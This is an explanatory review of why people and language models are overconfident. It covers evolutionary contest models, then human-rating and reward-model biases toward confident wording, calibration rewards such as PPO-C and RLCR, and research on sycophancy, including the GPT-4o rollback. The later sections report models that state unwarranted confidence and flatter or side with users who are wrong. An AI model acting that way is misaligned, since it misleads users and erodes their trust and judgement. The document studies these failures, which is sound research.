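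Overconfidence might also have evolved for a reason unrelated to persuasion. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built a mathematical model of two individuals who want the same resource. Nature published the paper in 2011 under the same title, and it is probably the best-known argument that selection could favour overconfidence.

Two individuals, each with a certain capability, decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If neither claims it, neither gains anything. If only one claims it, that one gets r without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the more capable one wins the resource.

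Individuals in the model misjudge their rivals' capability. If everyone could see everyone else's capability, nobody would fight, because the weaker one would give way. In the simplest version of the model, a rival looks stronger than it is by a fixed amount ε half the time and weaker by the same amount the other half. Individuals can also misjudge their own capability by an amount k, which is positive if they are overconfident and zero if they are accurate. An individual claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival.

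Suppose ε is 10 points. An overconfident individual whose k is also 10 never gives way to a weaker rival. If the rival looks 10 points too strong, the two mistakes cancel out, but if the rival looks 10 points too weak, they add up, and the individual challenges rivals up to 20 points stronger. An underconfident individual whose k is −10 never challenges a stronger rival, but half of the time it gives way to rivals up to 20 points weaker.

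In a population where everyone else is overconfident, they behave identically when the rival is more than 20 points stronger or weaker, so any difference in how well they do comes from closer contests.

| The rival is | Overconfident individual claims | Underconfident individual claims | The rival claims | Value of an extra claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 20 points weaker | Always | Half of the time | Half of the time | r − c/2 |
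| Up to 20 points stronger | Half of the time | Never | Always | −c |

The overconfident individual makes equally many extra claims in each row. It therefore does better overall if r − c/2 is greater than c, or in other words if

r/c > 3/2

Johnson and Fowler show that overconfidence is advantageous when a contested resource is worth more than 3/2 times the cost of a fight. If a fight costs 10 and the resource is worth 20, an extra claim gains 15 against a weaker rival and loses 10 against a stronger one. If the resource is worth only 12, the gain is 7 and the loss is still 10. Above the threshold, the only stable population is one in which everyone is equally overconfident, with k equal to ε, and accurate individuals can't displace them.

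Below the threshold, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and a population of individuals who judge their own ability accurately can be stable if their errors in judging rivals are small enough. A population of underconfident individuals is stable when the resource is worth less than a third of the harm from a fight.

Johnson and Fowler also simulated a version in which errors about rivals vary in size and follow a normal distribution. Overconfidence then takes over when the resource is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of fighting for it (r/c > 0.7), and underconfidence takes over below that threshold. An accurate population is stable only exactly at the threshold, which falls to about 0.45 if winners bear only a fifth of the cost that losers do. Greater uncertainty about rivals favours a larger bias in whichever direction is already advantageous.

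In the model, individuals overestimate their own capability and therefore overplace themselves relative to rivals. The model works without an audience that trusts confident people. Rivals never learn how confident their opponents are, so nobody can gain by bluffing. Overconfident individuals succeed only because they claim what stronger but more cautious rivals leave unclaimed, and because they don't walk away from contests they would win. The model therefore offers no support for the theory that overconfidence evolved to impress or deceive others, though both explanations could be true.

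The overconfidence that selection favours in the model can also leave everyone worse off. For example, two rivals might differ in strength by 15 points and compete for a resource worth 20, with a fight costing each of them 10. If both are accurate, only the stronger one claims the resource, and their joint gain is 20. If both are overconfident, the weaker one also claims it half of the time, and the resulting fights reduce their average joint gain to 10.

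In other models, biased agents gain an advantage without persuading anyone. In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), simulated states fought wars, and overconfident states came to predominate over accurate and underconfident ones. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) uses the centipede game, in which a pot grows as two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share and end the game or let it continue. A selfish player who reasons perfectly takes the larger share at the first opportunity, because she expects her opponent to do so on the next turn. Players who are too optimistic about continuing can reach the larger pots.

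### Biased beliefs and bold actions

An engineer can make a smoke alarm sound sooner by fitting a sensor that overstates the amount of smoke, or by keeping an accurate sensor and lowering the smoke level that triggers the alarm. A family in the house couldn't tell which he had done, because the alarm would go off at the same times either way.

The same ambiguity affects evolutionary explanations of overconfidence. Selection acts on what individuals do, so if bold behaviour increases reproductive success, selection could produce either people who overestimate themselves or people who judge themselves accurately and are willing to take risks.

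The second design seems better in principle. Suppose that someone has a 40% chance of winning a fight over a resource worth 30 units to her, and that fighting will do her 10 units of harm whether or not she wins. On average she gains 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2 units by fighting, so she should fight even though she will probably lose. She can work this out if she judges her chances accurately. An individual in Johnson and Fowler's model would fight only if it thought it was the stronger one, so it would need an inflated belief to make the right choice. If the resource were worth only 20 units, the person in the example would lose 2 on average by fighting, and an accurate belief would lead her to walk away. But she would fight if she wrongly believed that her chance was 60%, because she would then expect to gain 2.

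In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) argue that explanations based on conflict and on self-deception both have important gaps. They distinguish cognitive biases, which are distortions in what an individual believes, from outcome biases, which are distortions in what it does. A cognitive bias can be part of the best available design if the rest of the decision process compensates for it, whereas an outcome bias is by definition a worse choice. They also point out that beliefs are private experiences, which makes theories about them hard to test. In their view, a good explanation would have to include the mechanisms brains use to make decisions and how those mechanisms evolved.

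Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) take the opposing view in *The evolution of error*, published in the same journal issue. They accept that an individual who could accurately estimate every probability and potential loss would not need a biased belief. But brains have limited information and time. A false belief may require less processing than a calculation or be quicker to use, or it may have been able to evolve through a small change to an existing mechanism. A biased belief can also persist if every route to a better design passes through a worse one, because selection can't favour a change that is harmful now for the sake of a later improvement.

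In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfident individuals behave as if they had calculated the expected result of each contest and compared it with the risk, although they only judge who is stronger. Johnson and colleagues see two main advantages in the model. It shows how a bias can produce equally good decisions with much less information, and it explains where attitudes to risk might come from by tying them to how harmful mistakes are in a particular environment.

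This reply makes biased belief plausible, but it doesn't show that selection produced boldness that way. In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals can become bolder only through changes in their self-assessment, because their decision rule is fixed. A fairer test would let both evolve and include a realistic fitness penalty for the more demanding calculation, but nobody knows how large that penalty was for our ancestors.

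Selection could also change what individuals want. In *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, individuals repeatedly choose between a selfish action and one that benefits the group, and learn from the rewards. Those who end up taking the selfish action do better, so selection favours individuals who value its rewards more than their effect on survival and reproduction would justify. Someone with this bias would compete harder than an unbiased person, even if she didn't overrate her own ability.

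In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) used a model and an experiment to compare these possibilities. They found that people make more of the less serious errors to avoid the more serious ones. This requires only attention to the present consequences of each error, not an inherited bias. In their model, a cognitive bias could distort the beliefs that spread through a population by social learning, but beliefs often still moved in the right direction unless the bias was strong. They conclude that the effects of biased thinking may sometimes be hard to detect in what people do.

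The objection applies less directly to self-deception as a means of persuasion. A willingness to take risks won't hide doubts that show in a speaker's face, so he has a reason to change the belief itself. Von Hippel and Trivers therefore explain better why selection would distort beliefs, although their explanation depends more on listeners who catch liars but trust sincere people. Johnson and Fowler don't need such listeners, but they have more difficulty explaining why the belief has to be false.

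### Did natural selection favour it?

A model can show that selection would favour overconfidence under certain conditions, but evidence is still needed that those conditions existed. Johnson and Fowler suggest that, for most of human evolution, resources may have been valuable enough relative to the losses from fighting to meet their model's conditions, but nobody has measured that ratio. *Overconfidence is universal?*, a study of four populations, points out that the model also produces underconfidence at some ratios. If people had turned out to be underconfident, the same model could have explained it by assuming greater losses from fighting.

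That study also gives reason to doubt whether there is one general bias to explain. It measured overconfidence with a procedure meant to capture what people actually believe, and found that overconfidence varied systematically with the topic, how well people knew the task, and the incentives. Evolution could produce a bias that appears only in some situations, such as self-deception before an interview, but an evolutionary explanation would then have to predict those situations in advance.

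The quiz experiments by Moore and Healy are hard for the contest model to explain. People placed themselves too high on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones, though what they stood to win or lose hadn't changed. In the contest model, greater uncertainty makes a bias larger but does not reverse it. Moore and Healy's explanation, based on imperfect information, accounts for the reversal without assuming that overconfidence has an advantage. It does little to explain overprecision, but the same is true of the status studies and the contest model, which are mostly about how good people think they are.

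The philosopher Anneli Jefferson makes a broader criticism of the theory that people are optimistic or overconfident because missed opportunities harmed our ancestors more than failures did. She argues that the theory is hard to match to the data for conceptual reasons, and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

Evidence that overconfidence raises status also falls well short of showing that it increased reproduction. Natural selection would have favoured overconfidence only if the tendency was partly inherited and people who had it left more surviving descendants. A student who impresses a partner in a map-reading task, or a schoolboy who becomes more popular, has gained status that might have led to more children in an ancestral group, but none of these studies measured that effect. Overconfident people may also have died in fights or hunts that others avoided.

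The evidence is strongest that overconfidence brings social benefits today. There is also good evidence that people become more confident when they want status or expect to persuade someone. The evolutionary claim is plausible but largely untested. Johnson and Fowler note that overconfidence can spread without genetic change, through trial and error, imitation or learning. A young salesman who sees his most confident colleagues promoted can copy their manner within weeks, and he may come to believe what he says once customers start agreeing with him.

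## How human approval raises a model's stated confidence

Preference training can make a language model express more confidence. If people tend to choose the more confident of two answers, a reward model fitted to their choices will score confident answers higher, and training will lead the assistant to produce more of them. Researchers have found evidence for each of these steps. But human approval is only part of the explanation, because models overstate their confidence even before preference training, and rewards that don't depend on human opinion can make them even more confident.

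### Liking, trusting and relying on an answer

Someone who asks an assistant about a medicine may like the answer, trust the assistant in general, or rely on the answer by taking the medicine. Developers can train on her choice if she picks one response over another or clicks a thumbs-up button, but they usually learn nothing if she closes the window and takes the medicine.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured trust and reliance separately. They asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw the same answers with half of them hedged, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other impersonally ("It's not clear, but it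 seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

| What participants saw | Same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Thought it trustworthy (1–5) | Wanted to use it (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.90 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.86 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.00 | 3.36 |
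| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

When the system hedged in the first person, participants agreed with it less and were more accurate. They were also less willing to use the system, though they considered it no less trustworthy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. Gaertig and Simmons found a similar contrast with human advisors. People objected when an advisor said "I'm not sure" but not when the forecast itself included uncertainty.

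The hedges that helped people most therefore also made them less willing to use the system again, and a company that trained its model on that willingness would tend to remove them. But the benefit depended on how often the system was wrong. It was wrong half the time, so people gained by doubting it, and those with no AI answers did best. A first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the system was right. If a system is right 95% of the time, random hedges with these effects would lower accuracy overall.

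Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came closer to measuring what people like. Each of their 599 participants rated 18 responses, which included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers came in between, even though participants rated them as less accurate than correct ones. People can evidently doubt an answer and still prefer it to none, so a model trained on such ratings would be rewarded more for guessing than for refusing.

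Participants also didn't think a system that sometimes refused to answer was more accurate, when it did answer, than one that always answered. Explaining refusals increased participants' satisfaction, but only when refusals were rare.

How much people rely on a model's answer depends on its wording. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI agent's answers, then chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of answers that began with an expression of certainty, but only about 10% of those that began with a hedge. They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." as often as on expressions of certainty, so the confidence a model conveys is easy to overlook.

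A model can sound sure without saying that it is. In sample ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people judged how confident sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. A sentence that began "I'm positive" averaged 90, a plain statement about where two people first met averaged 78, and one that began "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55.

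Zhou and colleagues also had people play 50 rounds with feedback after each. Players scored 97% with an agent whose wording matched its accuracy. Players whose agent was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds scored only 86% in the later rounds, when its wording matched its accuracy again. Players whose agent had instead hedged five correct answers recovered to 98%. A rater who compares two answers and moves on to the next pair never experiences this lasting effect of overconfidence.

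Well-placed hedges can reduce reliance on errors without much effect on reliance on correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in two versions of a joint task. When hedges appeared on exactly the turns that were wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When hedges followed an automatic estimate of uncertainty, which missed some errors, acceptance of the missed errors rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

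### What raters choose

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone misleads the people who rate it. They told several language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

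The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. They also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though the researchers counted fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality ratings. An assertive tone may have raised the ratings, or better answers may have sounded more assertive, but the missed errors show that tone at least affected judgements of accuracy. In a separate analysis, refusing to answer lowered a response's overall rating far more than a factual error did.

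Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Each dataset paired chosen responses with rejected ones. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%, compared with 2.72% of chosen ones). Raters therefore favoured plain statements over both hedges and expressions of certainty, and users in the same paper treated plain statements as confident.

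These differences are small, and the datasets don't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves, because responses with hedges might also have been less accurate or less complete. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone deliberately, so their experiment is better evidence of bias, though their instructions could also have changed the content. Both papers used models and data from 2023 or earlier.

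Some developers now use other language models as judges, which doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored confident and hedged answers to job interview questions. All seven gave the hedged answers lower average scores, by between 0.41 and 1.30 points. In one pair, the confident answer said that Big-O notation, which is used to describe how an algorithm's running time grows, describes the worst case. The hedged answer said "mainly" the worst case, which is more accurate because programmers also use the notation for average cases.

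Developers can also tell judges to look for calibration. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for collecting preference data, judges are instructed to assess whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. A response can score well by being correct and confident or by saying precisely where it may be wrong. This removes the incentive to overstate confidence only if the judge can tell which answers are correct, but it shows that preference data can record more than simple approval.

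### What reward models learn

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedged answers. It ranked the three types much as the raters did, but the differences were far more pronounced.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models also favour high confidence scores. The researchers used RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. In some comparisons, the two responses were identical except for that number.

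The table gives results for two reward models, and for one of them after Leng and colleagues had corrected it.

| How often the reward model preferred | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3 reward model, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The better response, with no confidence scores | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| The better response with low confidence over the worse one with high confidence | 41% | 48% | 69% |
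| High confidence over low on the same better response | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence over low on the same worse response | 87% | 94% | 38% |

A single line of text made ArmoRM score the worse response higher in most cases. Both uncorrected models gave higher scores for high confidence, almost regardless of the response it came with.

This is strong evidence that reward models are biased, but weaker evidence that human raters caused the bias. Ordinary preference data seldom contain confidence scores, so raters probably never chose "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". The reward models may have treated a high number as a general sign of quality, like a good mark on an essay.

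*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) later tested five reward models, including the leader on a current ranking, with the kind of hedges that raters do see. It compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Zhou and colleagues had tested one of the five, and the other four were newer models with the same bias.

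Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining. A reward model converts each response into a long list of numbers before scoring it. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. If h is the list for a new response and p is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced h with

h − (p · h)p

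which removes the part of h that lies along p. The models then preferred hedged answers on questions where they had ranked a wrong answer above the correct one, and plain answers where they had ranked them correctly. They evidently had some information about which questions were hard for them, but the general dislike of hedging had hidden it.

Correcting a bias toward long responses may worsen the bias toward confident ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that models can write longer responses when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications. A developer who penalises length to prevent padding might therefore also discourage honest doubt.

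### What training does to stated confidence

Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. When prompted to say how sure they were, the models without preference training used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the preference-trained models did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues had also found that a preference-trained Llama 2 model sounded more assertive than a rival whose answers were of similar quality. However, those two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

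Leng and colleagues found the same tendency in numerical confidence. They asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a range of ratings, while their preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

They then trained their own models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. To see whether the reward model was the cause, they designed two ways to correct the reward.

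An ordinary reward model learns by reducing the following quantity, where R is the score it gives a response and σ is a function that converts a difference in scores into a probability:

−log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

This becomes smaller as the better response's lead grows. For their first correction, called PPO-M, Leng and colleagues trained an existing reward model further on responses with random high and low confidence scores, this time reducing

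−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

The first part teaches the model to favour high confidence on the better response, and the second to favour low confidence on the worse one. After the correction, the model favoured high confidence on 38% of the worse responses, down from 94% (last column of the table above).

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from a response, has the reward model score the rest, and then calculates

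reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and a response scores 1.5, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.9, and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. For a response that scores 0.5, 90% confidence lowers the reward to 0.1, and 10% raises it to 0.9.

Neither correction needs known correct answers, so both depend on the reward model's judgement of quality. A model would still get more reward for stating high confidence in a persuasive false answer that scores well. PPO-C's reward is also linear in s, so the model does best by stating 100% whenever a response is likely to score above average and 0% whenever it is likely to score below, even if its honest confidence is 70%.

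Leng and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 tests. To measure expected calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is overconfident in every group, its accuracy plus this error equals its average stated confidence. The last column below gives that sum as a rough estimate of average stated confidence, and the other figures are averages over all 24 tests.

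| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Approximate stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.7% | 37.8 points | 94% |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.4% | 36.2 points | 96% |
| PPO with requests for confidence, ordinary reward model | 59.2% | 38.8 points | 98% |
| PPO with requests for confidence, corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 59.9% | 30.7 points | 91% |
| PPO with corrected reward calculation (PPO-C) | 59.7% | 29.8 points | 89% |

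Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' tests, although they say it made calibration worse. Calibration error rose in 11 of the 24 tests and fell slightly on average. A model's calibration can improve because it is right more often, even if it sounds just as sure. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points, while its stated confidence apparently stayed above 98%.

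The effect of the reward model is clearer in the two versions trained on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. They were meant to differ only in whether the reward model had been corrected. The corrected version had lower calibration error in all 24 tests, with no loss of accuracy on average. Both corrected methods also did about as well as ordinary PPO on two tests of general helpfulness.

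The first correction also works with direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. It reduced a Mistral model's calibration error on common-sense questions from 18 to 5 points. Continuing ordinary preference training on the same responses produced about half of that improvement, so the confidence scores can't account for all of it.

### Overconfidence without approval

Rewarding correct answers can also encourage confident guessing, even if no person ever expresses a preference. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and anything else 0. "I don't know" therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average.

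Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed adding a penalty for miscalibration. In their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a model gives an answer and states its confidence q. Its reward is

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The penalty is the quadratic score that makes honesty the best policy for a human forecaster.

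Suppose a model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The honest claim gets the highest average reward. If the reward depended only on correctness, all three claims would average 0.70. The reward also has to include the correctness term, a, because with only the penalty a model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while the honest 70% answer would lose 0.21 on average. Under RLCR, the absurd answer gets 0 and the honest one averages 0.49. Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states a confidence equal to that answer's chance of being right.

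They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information. They also tested it on six datasets it hadn't trained on.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
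| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The sum of accuracy and calibration error suggests that training for correctness raised the base model's average stated confidence from about 93% to almost 100%, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by more than confidence, so calibration improved. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse.

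*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives a simpler account, in which ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration. For this model, that was true only outside the subject it was trained on.

The incentive to guess explains why a model would stop saying "I don't know". It is less clear why the model also began to state almost total confidence, since it gave no confidence scores during this training and the reward never depended on one. Training may have made its answers more decisive in general and raised its stated confidence as a side effect.

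RLCR also has the model reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers gave the correctness-only model the same instructions to reason about uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. When they told the RLCR model to skip that reasoning, its error was only 9 points.

Penalties other than the quadratic one can also make honesty the best policy, but they may push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence when it isn't perfectly honest. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls a reward biased towards overconfidence if the penalty for claiming slightly too much confidence is smaller than the penalty for claiming too little by the same amount. The quadratic penalty is symmetric, so a model with a 70%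 chance of being right is penalized equally for claiming 80% or 60%. A developer of medical software might reasonably prefer a reward biased towards underconfidence.

### How much of it comes from approval?

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of training on human feedback, because raters reward fluency and penalise admissions of ignorance. His argument is philosophical, not experimental. The evidence supports his description of the incentive, but not the conclusion that approval is the main cause.

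Most of the numerical overconfidence in these experiments preceded preference training. The Qwen base model claimed about 93% confidence on HotpotQA questions but answered only 40% correctly. Leng and colleagues' fine-tuned models claimed about 94% and were right 57% of the time. Approval may already have influenced these models indirectly, through training text written by preference-trained assistants. But a model could also learn overconfidence from the confident way people write on the internet.

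Approval can then add to this overconfidence. When Leng and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to score responses that included a confidence level, the average stated confidence rose from about 96% to 98%. The increase was small, but it could have been at most about 4 points. Correcting the reward model lowered the average to 91%. Human approval may not account for the whole 7-point difference, because the correction removed a bias but also rewarded low confidence on poor responses.

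Approval probably influences wording more. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested used more hedges than expressions of certainty until preference training reversed the pattern, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested still penalise hedges. Both findings fit what raters choose and what users say they like. A reward that checks only whether the final answer is correct gives "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" the same score.

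Separating the effects of the two kinds of reward exactly would require training the same base model with each, then measuring the confidence it expresses in words and in numbers on the same questions. None of these experiments did that. Many current assistants go through both kinds of training, so we can't trace their overconfidence to approval just by observing how they talk.

Calibration training is also limited because it can make a model's numerical confidence accurate without making its wording reflect that confidence. DeVilling imagines a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but words every answer as "The answer is X". The model is perfectly calibrated, yet a user who sees only the sentences will probably take all 50 answers as certain. A model trained with RLCR could mislead users in the same way unless the assistant shows them the number or puts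 it into words.

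## How human approval rewards agreement with the user

People who can't check an advisor's answers may judge him by whether he agrees with them, as well as by how sure he sounds. A language model trained on the approval of such users could then learn to agree with them even when the users are wrong. The size of this effect depends on how strongly people reward agreement and how much training amplifies that preference.

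### Trusting advisors who agree

A listener who never learns the right answers can still identify the better of two advisors by counting how often each agrees with her. Suppose she is right about 70% of questions that have two possible answers, and her advisors judge independently of her. An advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62% of questions, because both will be right on 56% and both wrong on 6%. An advisor who is right 60% of the time will agree with her on only 54%. The method fails if an advisor shares her mistakes or adjusts his answers to match hers.

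Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, created advisors for whom it failed. Their 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which box held more. They then heard a virtual advisor's opinion and gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants' first answers were right about 70% of the time. Each participant dealt with four advisors, including these two:

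| Advisor | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate but less agreeable | 5.5 times in 7 | 0.5 times in 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Agreeable but less accurate | 5.5 times in 7 | 2.5 times in 3 | 80% | 60% |

These two advisors behaved identically when the participant was right. When the participant was wrong, the accurate advisor usually gave the correct answer and the agreeable one usually repeated the mistake.

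Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. In this group, an advisor's accuracy explained about 20% of the variation in trust ratings, and agreement explained 6%. In the group without feedback, agreement explained 18% and accuracy had no detectable effect.

In the second group, accurate advisors still moved people's answers slightly more than inaccurate ones did, although agreement mattered more. Pescetelli and Yeung think people give more weight to agreement on questions where they feel sure, because a contradiction is good reason to doubt the advisor only when they are certain of their own answer. People tend to be surer when they are right, so an accurate advisor will agree with them more often on the questions where agreement counts most.

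In the doctoral thesis *Exploring Social Metacognition*, Jaquiery (2021) studied which advisors people choose. Participants first spent time with each of two advisors and then repeatedly picked one to hear from. Some did the dots task, and others estimated when historical events happened.

| Choice | Task | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeable advisor over a less agreeable one | Dots | 61% | – |
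| Agreeable advisor over a less agreeable one | Dates | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate advisor over an agreeable one | Dots | 54% | – |
| Accurate advisor over an agreeable one | Dates | 49% | 81% |

In the first row, the two advisors were equally accurate, so agreement didn't make their advice any more or less useful. People without feedback still preferred the advisor who agreed with them. When the agreeable advisor was clearly less accurate, people without feedback showed no preference on average, and those with feedback strongly preferred the more accurate one.

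Preferences varied widely around the 54% average. About half of the participants in that experiment clearly preferred one advisor, but they split fairly evenly between the two. The 49% is less certain because it comes from only 14 people. Agreement attracts people who can't check an advisor, but Jaquiery's results don't show that people generally prefer it to accuracy, even without feedback.

Users usually tell a language model what they think before it answers, so its agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right than agreement from an independent advisor would be. Users who treat the model's agreement as independent will trust the model too much and become too sure of their own views.

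### Advice that takes the user's side

Users often ask for advice on questions that have no answer key, such as who was to blame for an argument. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with people on this kind of advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

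The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The model was set up either to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial systems do or to be less accommodating. After talking to the sycophantic version, participants rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

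They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They rated its responses 9% higher in quality, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper. Participants who read about an imaginary conflict also rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher.

This is good evidence that agreement raises approval, because participants were randomly assigned to a model. It doesn't show how often people would prefer the agreeing response if they compared the two directly. Each participant saw only one kind of response, but a rater who sees both may notice that one leaves out the other person's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, so people who saw only its replies had less reason to reconsider.

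OpenAI met a similar problem when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's fuller account described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company initially thought the changes may have caused the problem in combination. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, it also said it believed that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

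Some of OpenAI's testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article. But OpenAI launched the update because it did well in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions of a product. Those tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If users click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, the same bias will affect both the training and the test meant to catch problems with it.

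OpenAI's account makes it plausible that approval clicks caused the sycophancy, but the company changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the clicks.

### How training can magnify a preference

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is a standard source for the claim that training on preference data makes models sycophantic. It reports that five AI assistants were sycophantic, and that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities.

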